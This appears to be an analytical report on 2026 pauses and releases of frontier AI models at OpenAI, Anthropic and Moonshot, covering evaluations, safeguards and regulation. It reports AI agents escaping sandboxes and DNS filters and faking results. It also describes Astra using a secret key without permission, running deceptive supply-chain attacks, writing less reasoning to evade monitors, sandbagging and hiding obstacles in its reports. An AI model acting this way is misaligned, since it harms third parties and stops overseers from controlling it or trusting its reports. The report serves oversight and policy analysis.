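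One argument for pausing after an incident is that incidents reveal problems that tests missed. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real, but it now includes one in its tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR had documented 44 cases in which developers' agents broke out of tests, faked results or acted against their users' intentions. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with enough access to run the models and examine their training data.

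This is a good reason to study incidents but a weak one for waiting until they happen. OpenAI's staff had seen agents communicating and reaching the internet in May, and Anthropic had months of transcripts that nobody had read closely enough. If OpenAI had stopped ExploitGym on 27 June until someone understood the message board, it would have delayed a test but probably prevented the break-in two weeks later.

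## OpenAI pauses Astra over a capability it cannot rule out

OpenAI was still moving research jobs into stronger sandboxes after the Hugging Face break-in when tests of Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the break-in, gave it a second reason to slow down. On the night of 6 August 2026, after a few days of testing, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. The next day it announced this and paused internal work on Astra that lacked stricter security controls.

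OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing the model on 3 September. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quoted a White House official as saying that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

### Acting before there is proof

A developer can pause when tests prove that a model has crossed a threshold, or when tests cannot rule that out. Suppose a model breaks into two of five well-protected systems and the testers run out of time on the other three. Two systems may not count as "many", so a developer that waits for proof would carry on, while one that acts on what it cannot rule out would pause to finish the tests.

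OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that better prompts, longer runs or different tools could bring out abilities that the tests missed, so waiting for proof is risky. Proof also takes time. OpenAI took 25 days to go from its first warning to the designation, and without a pause Astra would have been running commands on the company's machines under the old controls during that time.

The choice also depends on the consequences of a mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the model is Critical, *H* the expected damage if it is and the developer carries on, and *C* the loss from pausing. If a pause would prevent the damage, it is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. If the damage would be 50 times the loss from pausing, any chance above 2% is enough. Nobody can estimate *H* precisely for a new kind of attack, but a developer needs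 less evidence for a narrow pause than for a broad one because *C* is smaller.

Nobody can completely rule out a capability, so the "cannot rule out" standard, taken literally, would stop every new model. In practice, the developer decides how much doubt is too much. OpenAI did not publish a probability for Astra or explain why it had been able to rate earlier models no higher than High.

Some press reports described OpenAI's assessment as more certain than it was. Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, wrote that OpenAI had assessed Astra's abilities as "critical", and Fortune reported on 18 August that the company had determined this. OpenAI wrote that same day only that Astra "may meet" the threshold. That difference determines which of the framework's rules applied in August.

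### What stopped and what continued

Work on Astra could continue if it took place in an isolated environment with encrypted weights, monitoring, and restricted access to networks and tools. By 18 August, some of Astra's training and testing met the new requirements, but a significant number of jobs were still paused.

| Date | OpenAI's view of Astra | What was on hold | What could go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
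| 7 August | Could be Critical | Internal Astra work without the new controls | Astra work that met them |
| 18 August | May be Critical | Many Astra jobs; the largest planned RL run | Some Astra training and testing; smaller RL runs |
| 1 September | Critical | Some small experimental training runs | The largest RL run, restarted on 28 August; preparations for release |
| 3 September | Critical, with sufficient safeguards | Advanced cyber work for most users | Release to customers |

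The monitoring rule applied the principle behind the pause to individual jobs. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages OpenAI's safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the job unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. From 7 August, OpenAI required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, including in its own staff's everyday work.

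OpenAI also required Astra to pass a set of alignment tests and spend an initial period in restricted use before employees could use it widely as a coding agent.

It is hard to tell how much of the slowdown the Astra finding caused. At a security conference earlier that week, OpenAI's Michael Dalton had said the company was already "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", Axios reported. OpenAI attributed its two-week pause in RL training to both the break-in and Astra.

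### The evidence for a Critical rating

One of OpenAI's tests was ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model gets the source code, a short description and the fix, and has to build an exploit. The benchmark gives partial credit for 16 intermediate achievements and full credit if any of five attempts lets the model run code of its choice.

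Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tested. But it may have seen some of these flaws during training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled one from 2024 and used that instead. OpenAI accepts that the score may be inflated.

The company therefore built a newer test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra managed to run its own code much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also discovered two zero-days and used them in an exploit chain. This is better evidence of skill than the perfect score because Astra could not have memorised the answers. However, most of the work started from known flaws in one piece of software, while the Critical threshold concerns zero-days in many systems.

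The expert tests came closer to that threshold. OpenAI's security staff gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to find and exploit unknown flaws. Astra could search the web and run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts supervised it for safety and checked its results but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer its research.

After 29 hours, Astra had a chain of exploits that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when somebody opened a web file. The experts then found that the version Astra had attacked lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

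In a separate test on a hardened operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user account to full control. OpenAI reported the flaws to the makers of both products and kept the product names secret, which protects users but prevents outsiders from checking how secure the targets were.

OpenAI still had to judge whether a browser and an operating system were enough to count as "many" hardened systems. Irregular's tests, which used current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws, provided mixed evidence. Astra solved 86 of 226 tasks and Sol solved 34. Astra's successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but neither model solved any of the seven hardest tasks. Irregular recorded no success against a fully hardened target, so it and OpenAI may have meant different things by "hardened".

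Another test was more relevant to internal work. OpenAI chose 22 targets similar to software in its own systems, including programs that run code, read files or control traffic to the internet. Astra broke into ten of them and Sol into one. OpenAI says these programs are only one layer of its defences and that its security does not depend on them. But if Astra can get through that layer nearly half the time, OpenAI has to rely much more on the others.

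### Did OpenAI halt development?

OpenAI slowed Astra's development in August but never stopped it completely, although its framework tells it to "halt further development" of a Critical model.

OpenAI can argue that it complied because the instruction applies only to a model that has reached Critical, and it did not designate Astra as Critical until 1 September. Before then, it was required only to have safeguards during development, and it paused the Astra work that lacked them. By the time it made the designation, it considered the new safeguards sufficient, so it no longer had a reason to halt. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk* also described the August measures as following the framework.

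The argument that OpenAI broke its rule starts from the fact that a model can be dangerous before anyone designates it Critical. If Astra was Critical on 1 September, it may well have been Critical on 7 August, when OpenAI let some of its training continue. OpenAI also restarted its largest RL run, for future versions of Astra, four days before the designation. Its account of the browser and operating system tests has no dates, so outsiders cannot tell whether it already had the decisive evidence when it restarted that run. A company has a reason to keep testing if it can put off a halt by delaying the designation.

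Nor could anyone outside the company compare the new safeguards with a Critical standard, because OpenAI still had not published one.

The wording supports what OpenAI did in early August. The restart on 28 August is harder to defend because it depends on a standard that outsiders could not see and a designation whose timing OpenAI controlled. The security consultant John Strand told Muncaster that these companies had shown "again and again" that nobody can simply assume they will do the right thing. A rule that treated any model as Critical until its developer had ruled out Critical capability would at least remove the incentive to delay the designation.

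### Misuse: what a refusal rate leaves out

OpenAI wanted Astra's safeguards to cover misuse and unauthorised action. For misuse, the company considered three kinds of catastrophe: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, an attack on critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions of dollars.

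OpenAI's main published evidence that Astra resists misuse is a set of cyber jailbreak tests in which Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, compared with 59% for Sol. The comparison probably overstates Astra's advantage. According to the system card, automated attackers wrote the prompts in OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests to defeat earlier models, which made a lower score for Sol likely. To check whether Astra had merely learned to resist familiar attackers, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker not used in training.

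The attacker can also try again. Suppose Astra refuses each request independently with probability 0.915. The chance that it refuses ten in a row is 0.915¹⁰, or about 41%, so at least one of the ten succeeds about 59% of the time. To keep that chance below 1%, the model would have to refuse about 99.9% of requests.

Real requests are not independent. Ten versions of the same question may all fail for the same reason, while an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better with every attempt. The tests also left out the classifiers that protect the public product. If a classifier independently blocked 95% of the requests that Astra failed to refuse, the chance of at least one success in ten would fall from 59% to about 4%. A complete attack usually requires more than one harmful answer.

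A refusal rate alone therefore cannot be an exit condition. A useful condition would specify how many attempts an attacker gets, which safeguards are active, how much help counts as a success and how quickly the company must detect the attacker. OpenAI published one result closer to this form, for attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. The security firm Gray Swan found that an attacker given 15 attempts succeeded at least once in an estimated 8.5% of cases with Astra and 27% with Sol.

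### Unauthorised action: what no failures can prove

OpenAI's most prominent evidence on unauthorised action is its ExploitGym test with two nearby services planted as targets. Sol attacked these services in 56% of tests, while Astra never attacked them. Astra solved the assigned task legitimately in only 1.3% of cases, so it had many chances to cheat after failing.

OpenAI had penalised cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks but had not trained Astra on copies of this test, so the result suggests that Astra applied what it had learned to a new situation. But on 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the result does not establish that Astra would respect every limit in the real world.

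A model that passes every test may still fail in use. Suppose a model passes 300 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. At that rate, the model would fail about 1,000 times in 100,000 tasks. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 tests without a failure.

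This calculation assumes that the tests resemble the model's real work. Thousands of runs against the same two planted services would provide very little evidence about whether a model might steal a password or deceive a stranger.

OpenAI did find failures when it looked more widely. In office tasks where the model met a warning or an access restriction, Astra tried to get around it 19% of the time, compared with 64% for Sol. The company also replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks in a simulation. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 of Sol's. In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra extracted a secret access key from a running service and used it to read messages without asking permission.

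These results support OpenAI's claim that Astra behaves better than Sol, but they do not show that Astra reliably stays within its permissions. A developer could decide that 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks are acceptable if other safeguards catch them. The developer should choose the acceptable number before running the test.

### The UK institute's simulation

AISI ran a different test and got a very different result. It placed Astra in simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet appeared to be open by accident, then watched for supply-chain attacks that nobody had asked for. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker hides harmful code in software that other people install.

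Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers, used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, and sent harmful code to open-source projects. In some runs, it first built trust by contributing useful code.

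Both tests had the misuse safeguards turned off, but they differed in almost every other way.

| | OpenAI's planted targets | AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| The temptation | Two internal services close to the task | Open-source projects that seemed to be on the internet |
| The environment | Isolated software that the model could attack | Other language models invented the result of every action |
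| Modelled on | The Hugging Face break-in | Supply-chain attacks by models on real projects |
| Sol | Attacked in 56% of tests | Completed an attack in 6.3% of runs |
| Astra | No attacks | Completed an attack in 29.2% of runs |

The results do not contradict each other, because Astra may have learned not to attack the systems around a test but not that outside projects are also off limits. The ranking of the two models reversed between the tests, so a developer that ran only one test would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about which model was safer.

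Clearer instructions made attacks much less common. In earlier results that OpenAI published at launch, Astra carried out attacks in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when AISI explicitly ruled out the internet. But customers often write vague instructions, and a developer cannot rely on them to list everything an agent must not attack.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did, but this is an improvement only if the model waits for a real answer. Astra received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

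The main objection to AISI's result is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. A model that attacks only because it knows nothing is real would be much less dangerous. But models have been wrong about this before. In July, Claude Mythos 5 treated signs of the real internet as part of an exercise. AISI also found 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs of its own cyber test that month. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and Sol, with its cyber classifiers off, took the other two.

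AISI considers it possible that Astra would attempt such attacks outside a simulation, but notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block them. OpenAI had the earlier results before it released Astra, so it knew that good behaviour in its own test had not carried over to this one. Its decision to release the model therefore depended heavily on the other safeguards.

### A model that is harder to monitor

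Monitoring is supposed to stop unauthorised actions that training has not prevented. OpenAI extended its internal monitoring system to customers. Automated monitors check Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and they can stop a task. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol.

Part of the reason is that Astra writes down less of its reasoning. AISI tested how well the models could solve competition maths problems without writing any reasoning. Astra succeeded half the time on problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with less than 4 minutes for Sol, although AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems before. Astra also has more control than Sol over the reasoning it does write. In reasoning texts of about 1,000 tokens, it followed instructions about form or content 61% of the time, compared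 with 16% for Sol.

OpenAI tested whether this could defeat its monitors by telling Astra to attack a planted target. When Astra knew a monitor was reading its reasoning, it wrote much less, and the monitor missed some attacks. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack. Actions that are destructive in themselves are therefore still fairly easy to detect.

Deliberate underperformance is harder to catch, because a wrong answer can look like an honest mistake. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, the first layer of its regular monitoring system caught almost none of the cases. OpenAI's results do not show that Astra hides its abilities without being told to. Still, a developer that cannot detect underperformance will find it harder to rule out a Critical capability in its next model.

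Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, was cautious for a related reason. In one of its tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But at one of the highest reasoning settings, Astra mentioned in 41% of tests that it might be under evaluation. Apollo had only three days to test the model and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence about its alignment.

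OpenAI decided to release Astra anyway because it broke fewer safety restrictions overall than Sol in the company's tests. OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient after its internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation. OpenAI says it will not accept a further loss of monitorability "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment. That limit could become a trigger for a future pause, but the system card does not specify it.

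### Limited access and the evidence since release

Most customers received a restricted version of Astra. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that this version could help with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security flaws but would not create exploits. OpenAI limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and would later extend access to trusted users of its Daybreak programme.

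Ordinary users also faced false alarms. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user might have to review an action before Astra continued. If software called the model directly, the task would just stop. In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, the company acknowledged that the limits would also prevent some businesses and public agencies from fixing vulnerabilities.

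Nick Mo, who runs Ridge Security Technology, told Muncaster that such limits make matters worse because criminals can already use open-weight models with similar abilities. His concern about defenders is reasonable, but his claim that the abilities are similar is doubtful. In July, AISI found that the best open-weight models were several months behind closed ones. Astra was also a large step beyond Sol, which had been released only that summer.

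AISI's results in December strengthened the case for the Critical rating. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it was able to finish in Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. Sol never succeeded. AISI gave the models a goal but did not plant a route to it. This closely resembles the part of OpenAI's threshold about carrying out new attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal. OpenAI's own expert tests had focused on finding and exploiting individual flaws.

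The median successful run took Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, Help Net Security reported. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took 15.4 hours and cost $168. However, a setup mistake let both models reach protected internal services from the start. AISI had also turned off a Windows password-protection feature because it did not work well in the simulation.

OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that customers receive the model with stricter safeguards, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. That is a fair point about the danger from the public product. The December results support OpenAI's caution in August, but they cannot show that it was right to release Astra in September, because AISI ran the tests with the safeguards switched off. To judge the release, outsiders would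 need to know how often those safeguards have failed with real customers.

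## OpenAI and Anthropic hold back releases in autumn 2026

Three weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI said it would stop all work in which its most capable models used tools. Days later, it abandoned the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In November, Anthropic disclosed that it was withholding new models from general release. OpenAI was dissatisfied with how its models behaved, and Anthropic thought its misuse classifiers were too weak for the models it was preparing to sell. Neither company cited a newly found capability as the reason.

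The heads of both companies had recently said that AI development should slow down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), made the case on 12 September in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI was advancing much faster because companies were using it to build the next models, a process called recursive self-improvement. He also feared that more capable agents might repeat the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that within six to twelve months, a group of such agents might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

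Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving developers time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators time to confirm it, while training continues. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a reply in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier".

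### OpenAI stops its models from using tools

On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got around a restriction on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the agent evaded DNS filtering, which limits the internet addresses a machine can look up. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September, it had said it would also "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models.

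The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) linked the pause to incidents over the summer. OpenAI's own report instead attributes the pause to the escape on 20 September, although the earlier incidents may have made the company more willing to act.

The September pause was broader than the steps OpenAI took in July and August, when it stopped tool-using inference and RL training separately. The announcement's literal wording might even cover customers' use of Astra, but the press reported it as a pause in training. OpenAI also acted faster than in July, starting a general pause within five days of the escape.

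OpenAI's condition for resuming training was vague. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. On 17 November, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) said the company had "only recently resumed", after cutting off the models' internet access. Bloomberg calls the pause brief but doesn't date the restart, so we can be certain only that the pause lasted less than eight weeks.

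Cutting a connection is safer than filtering it, and an engineer can check that the connection is gone. But cutting it does not make a model less inclined to look for a way out. An agent might still get out through an internal server, as in the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI also has to secure every service that a training run can reach.

### GPT-6.1 Astra never reaches customers

OpenAI had been expected to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It dropped those plans after internal tests found problems with the model's safety, alignment and handling of task permissions, according to Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* dates the decision to 28 September and says OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns.

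OpenAI said publicly that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done. These two faults make each other worse. Suppose a customer asks an agent to speed up a website. The agent finds an administrator's password in a file, uses it to turn off a firewall, and reports only that the site is now faster, so the customer does not know that the firewall needs to be turned back on.

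The explanation Bloomberg quotes includes no test score, so it does not show how far the model fell short. Astra itself had not always respected restrictions in OpenAI's tests. GPT-6.1 may have been worse than Astra, or OpenAI may have raised its standard after the escape on 20 September.

Different press reports called the release delayed, dropped or scrapped, and Hale (2026) predicted delays under the headline *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1, but for customers waiting for a better Astra the decision worked more like a pause, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, roughly two to seven weeks after the planned date.

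It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 fixed the problems. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends it for customers' "hardest projects", where agents work longest without supervision. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this on a page headed "Blocker Deception". GPT-6.2 therefore did worse than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, on a problem very close to one of the two faults that had led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1.

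Other results got worse too. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol were easier to jailbreak. It adjusted what they refuse, which thezvi says partly solved the problem. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI had promised at Astra's launch to limit any further loss of monitorability but did not specify the limit, so outsiders cannot tell how close GPT-6.2 came to it.

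OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and defended the release by saying it had applied its strongest safeguards yet. This defense addresses concerns about misuse better than concerns about the model's conduct, because no classifier warns a user who receives an incomplete report.

### Anthropic's separate delays

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic listed its shares, Amodei disclosed that the company had held back several activities. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He presents Anthropic's measures as ways to slow down without stopping.

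The best-known measure is a delay in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a very large dataset. The delay affects a model that does not exist yet. Anthropic separately kept some finished models from general release and limited its own staff's use of another.

Some reports confused Anthropic's release pause with its six-week delay in pretraining. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) said that a delay in public release would give researchers six more weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also treated the training delay as a release pause. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* and Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* distinguished the two.

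| Measure | What Anthropic holds back | Reason | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-release pause | Sale of some new frontier models to all customers | Misuse classifiers below Anthropic's standard | When the classifiers are good enough |
| Limited internal deployment | Full use of one frontier model by staff | More testing; stronger monitoring and controls | No date given |
| Pretraining delay | The start of training for the next generation | Better security for the weights; better alignment | January at the earliest |
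| 14-day wait | Use of each new frontier model in research on stronger successors | An experiment in limiting recursive self-improvement | 14 days after training |

Finishing work on weight security would allow pretraining to start, but it would not improve the misuse classifiers. Anyone who confuses the first and third rows might mistakenly expect the held-back models to go on sale in January.

### A classifier standard without a number

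In a passage Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had paused general release because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The pause pushed back "some model launches", but the passage doesn't name the models or give their original dates.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary. The pause may have started later or applied only to more capable models. Fable 5.2 could also have been one of the late launches.

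A classifier that is adequate for one model can be inadequate for a more capable one, because the expected damage from an attempted attack is the chance that it gets past the safeguards multiplied by the damage it then does. Before Fable 5's release, an automated attacker succeeded in 5.4% of cases. If a successful attack with a new model would do four times as much damage, the success rate would have to fall to about 1.4% to keep the expected damage the same.

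Anthropic could probably lower the success rate quickly by having the classifier block anything slightly suspicious. But that would also interrupt honest customers more often, as happened when Fable 5 returned in July. A release pause gives the company time to build a classifier that better distinguishes attackers from defenders.

The passage does not specify whether Anthropic wants a success rate of 1% or 0.1%, how long an attacker should have to try, or how many false alarms the company will accept. Anthropic sets the standard and decides when its classifiers meet it. If sales suffered, it could lower the standard without outsiders noticing.

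Misuse classifiers would not be enough for the model whose internal use Anthropic limited, because the main concern with staff use is unauthorised action. Anthropic continued testing the model and strengthened its monitoring and controls. Amodei describes this delay in the past tense, so it may have ended by the time he wrote. Unlike the 24-hour hold on Mythos Preview in February, this restriction let some use continue during testing.

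### What the six weeks are for

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January because it wanted better security and alignment than it had at the time. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that models already on sale are unaffected. Anthropic may extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress by January.

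Anthropic is using the time to make its models harder to steal. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own. It has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei considers that number typical of what AI tools are finding across the industry, but without a breakdown by severity, it is hard to judge from that number how exposed the weights were.

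Anthropic is improving its pretraining data and RL environments to make its models better aligned. Before adopting important new training methods, it also checks whether they would make a model less safe or harder to monitor. More than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, are moving to safety and security projects. Reassigning them slows the development of new abilities more directly than a later start date does, as long as they stay in their new jobs.

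The rest of Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, according to Business Today. This reduces the effect of the delay, because researchers can keep improving the methods they will use in January. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that the six weeks will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Even so, six weeks of work on weight security could be worthwhile if it prevents a theft.

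### The 14-day wait

Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reports that Amodei calls the delay an experiment and a small first step. Staff can use the model for safety, security and alignment work as soon as the company approves it for internal use.

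The wait gives Anthropic time to find faults before a model influences its successor. Without it, a model with a hidden tendency to exceed its permissions could start writing training code or designing RL environments on its first day. Some evidence suggests that AI already speeds up this work. Tech Trenches reports that METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times). It also reports that about 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI, and that the company redacted much of the evidence.

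Amodei wants a law requiring all frontier developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model in this way, and allowing a qualified agency to extend the wait. How much that slows a company depends on how often it trains such models. If it trains one every 60 days, a 14-day wait keeps its researchers on the previous model about a quarter of the time, and a 60-day wait keeps them one model behind all the time.

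Lifland expects a mandatory wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. He expects the 14-day version to delay it by about two weeks if Anthropic continues the practice. Both estimates are medians with wide uncertainty. He welcomes the idea but wants a longer wait.

The 14-day rule is hard to enforce even inside the company. An engineer who asks the new model to speed up a safety test may produce code that also speeds up ordinary training. Anthropic decides which work is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that Amodei's essay does not provide for compliance checks or a published log of the jobs that used the model.

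### Giving regulators the power to block

Amodei proposes legislation based on risk assessments, independent testing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, limits on recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of development. Companies would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they start training a frontier model or deploying one internally. The government could block releases, internal deployment or training that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, but would have to follow a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.

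Regulators could control the pace by limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research, or by blocking the training or deployment of any model that passes a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. Johnson reports that Amodei is open to both but prefers the second because it gives companies a reason to build better safeguards. Amodei suggests that the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence could decide when a pause is warranted.

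This would turn Anthropic's reason for pausing into a legal rule. For example, if a model could build exploits for well-protected browsers, the center might require strong misuse classifiers before release and secure weights before further training. A developer that lacked only the classifiers could continue training. The center would have to define the threshold and the safeguards itself rather than rely on a company's private standard.

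Lifland prefers limits on computing power. He argues that, given the current science of risk assessment, officials cannot decide which models to block without making contested judgements. He still thinks the government should have the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh risks to the public against their own benefits. A computing limit avoids some of those judgements, but a company with excellent safeguards would face the same limit as one with none.

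thezvi supports much of the package but asks who would audit the risk assessments and decide whether they were good enough. He worries that a company could write one that satisfies the law without revealing much. He agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that compliance should not shield a company from lawsuits.

A draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress was much weaker, according to Tech Trenches. Politico reported on it in October, and the full text leaked three days later. Only the Commerce Department could have asked to halt a model, and a federal judge would have had to agree. The department would have needed to show an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, though an Anthropic policy lead soon said the company would revise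 that part.

### Doubts about motives, and the replies

Critics had questioned Amodei's motives before the second essay. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote in September that Amodei was very concerned about AI, but not enough to delay Anthropic's share listing. Karpf also doubted the value of outside monitors who, unlike bank regulators, are not backed by government penalties.

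The listing raised $81 billion, the most on record, according to KTVU. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when Amodei announced the training delay, so the decision did not appear to alarm investors. But the rise is weak evidence that investors reward safety announcements, because MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes that day, and funds that track them had to buy the shares.

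Anthropic had already disclosed the pretraining delay on 26 October in its S-1, the document US companies file before selling shares to the public. Tech Trenches complains that the company described the delay to investors as a business risk and later to everyone else as leadership on safety. The filing makes it more likely that the delay is real, because a false statement there could bring legal trouble. The filing also makes it unlikely that the delay was a response to the rumours of an encryption breakthrough at Anthropic, which Nolan says circulated the weekend before the essay.

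Nobody outside the company has confirmed the original November date. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that transferring so many researchers was a real sacrifice, and a third expected an employee to speak out if the delay was a sham.

Amodei answers doubts about Anthropic's motives by saying that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead. In October, he wrote on X that Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos from February to June. He also accepts that nobody should treat self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, and argues for a law on that basis.

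Neither company's restraint stopped its rival from releasing models. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 within weeks of OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1. Eight days later, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and said the model beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. Amodei argues that responsible companies can still influence their competitors, because job candidates and customers reward good practice, which other companies then copy.

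On the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called on every frontier developer to commit to not building superintelligence if doing so would mean losing control. Tech Trenches points out that their statement contains no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body.

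## Moonshot weakens Kimi K3.1 Pro instead of withholding it

Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, planned to let anyone download its newest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it could not restrict access the way OpenAI and Anthropic had. When it introduced the model on 24 October 2026, the company said it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking. It published the weights eleven days later. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents the model as the company's most capable open-weight model in its size class, with major advances in coding.

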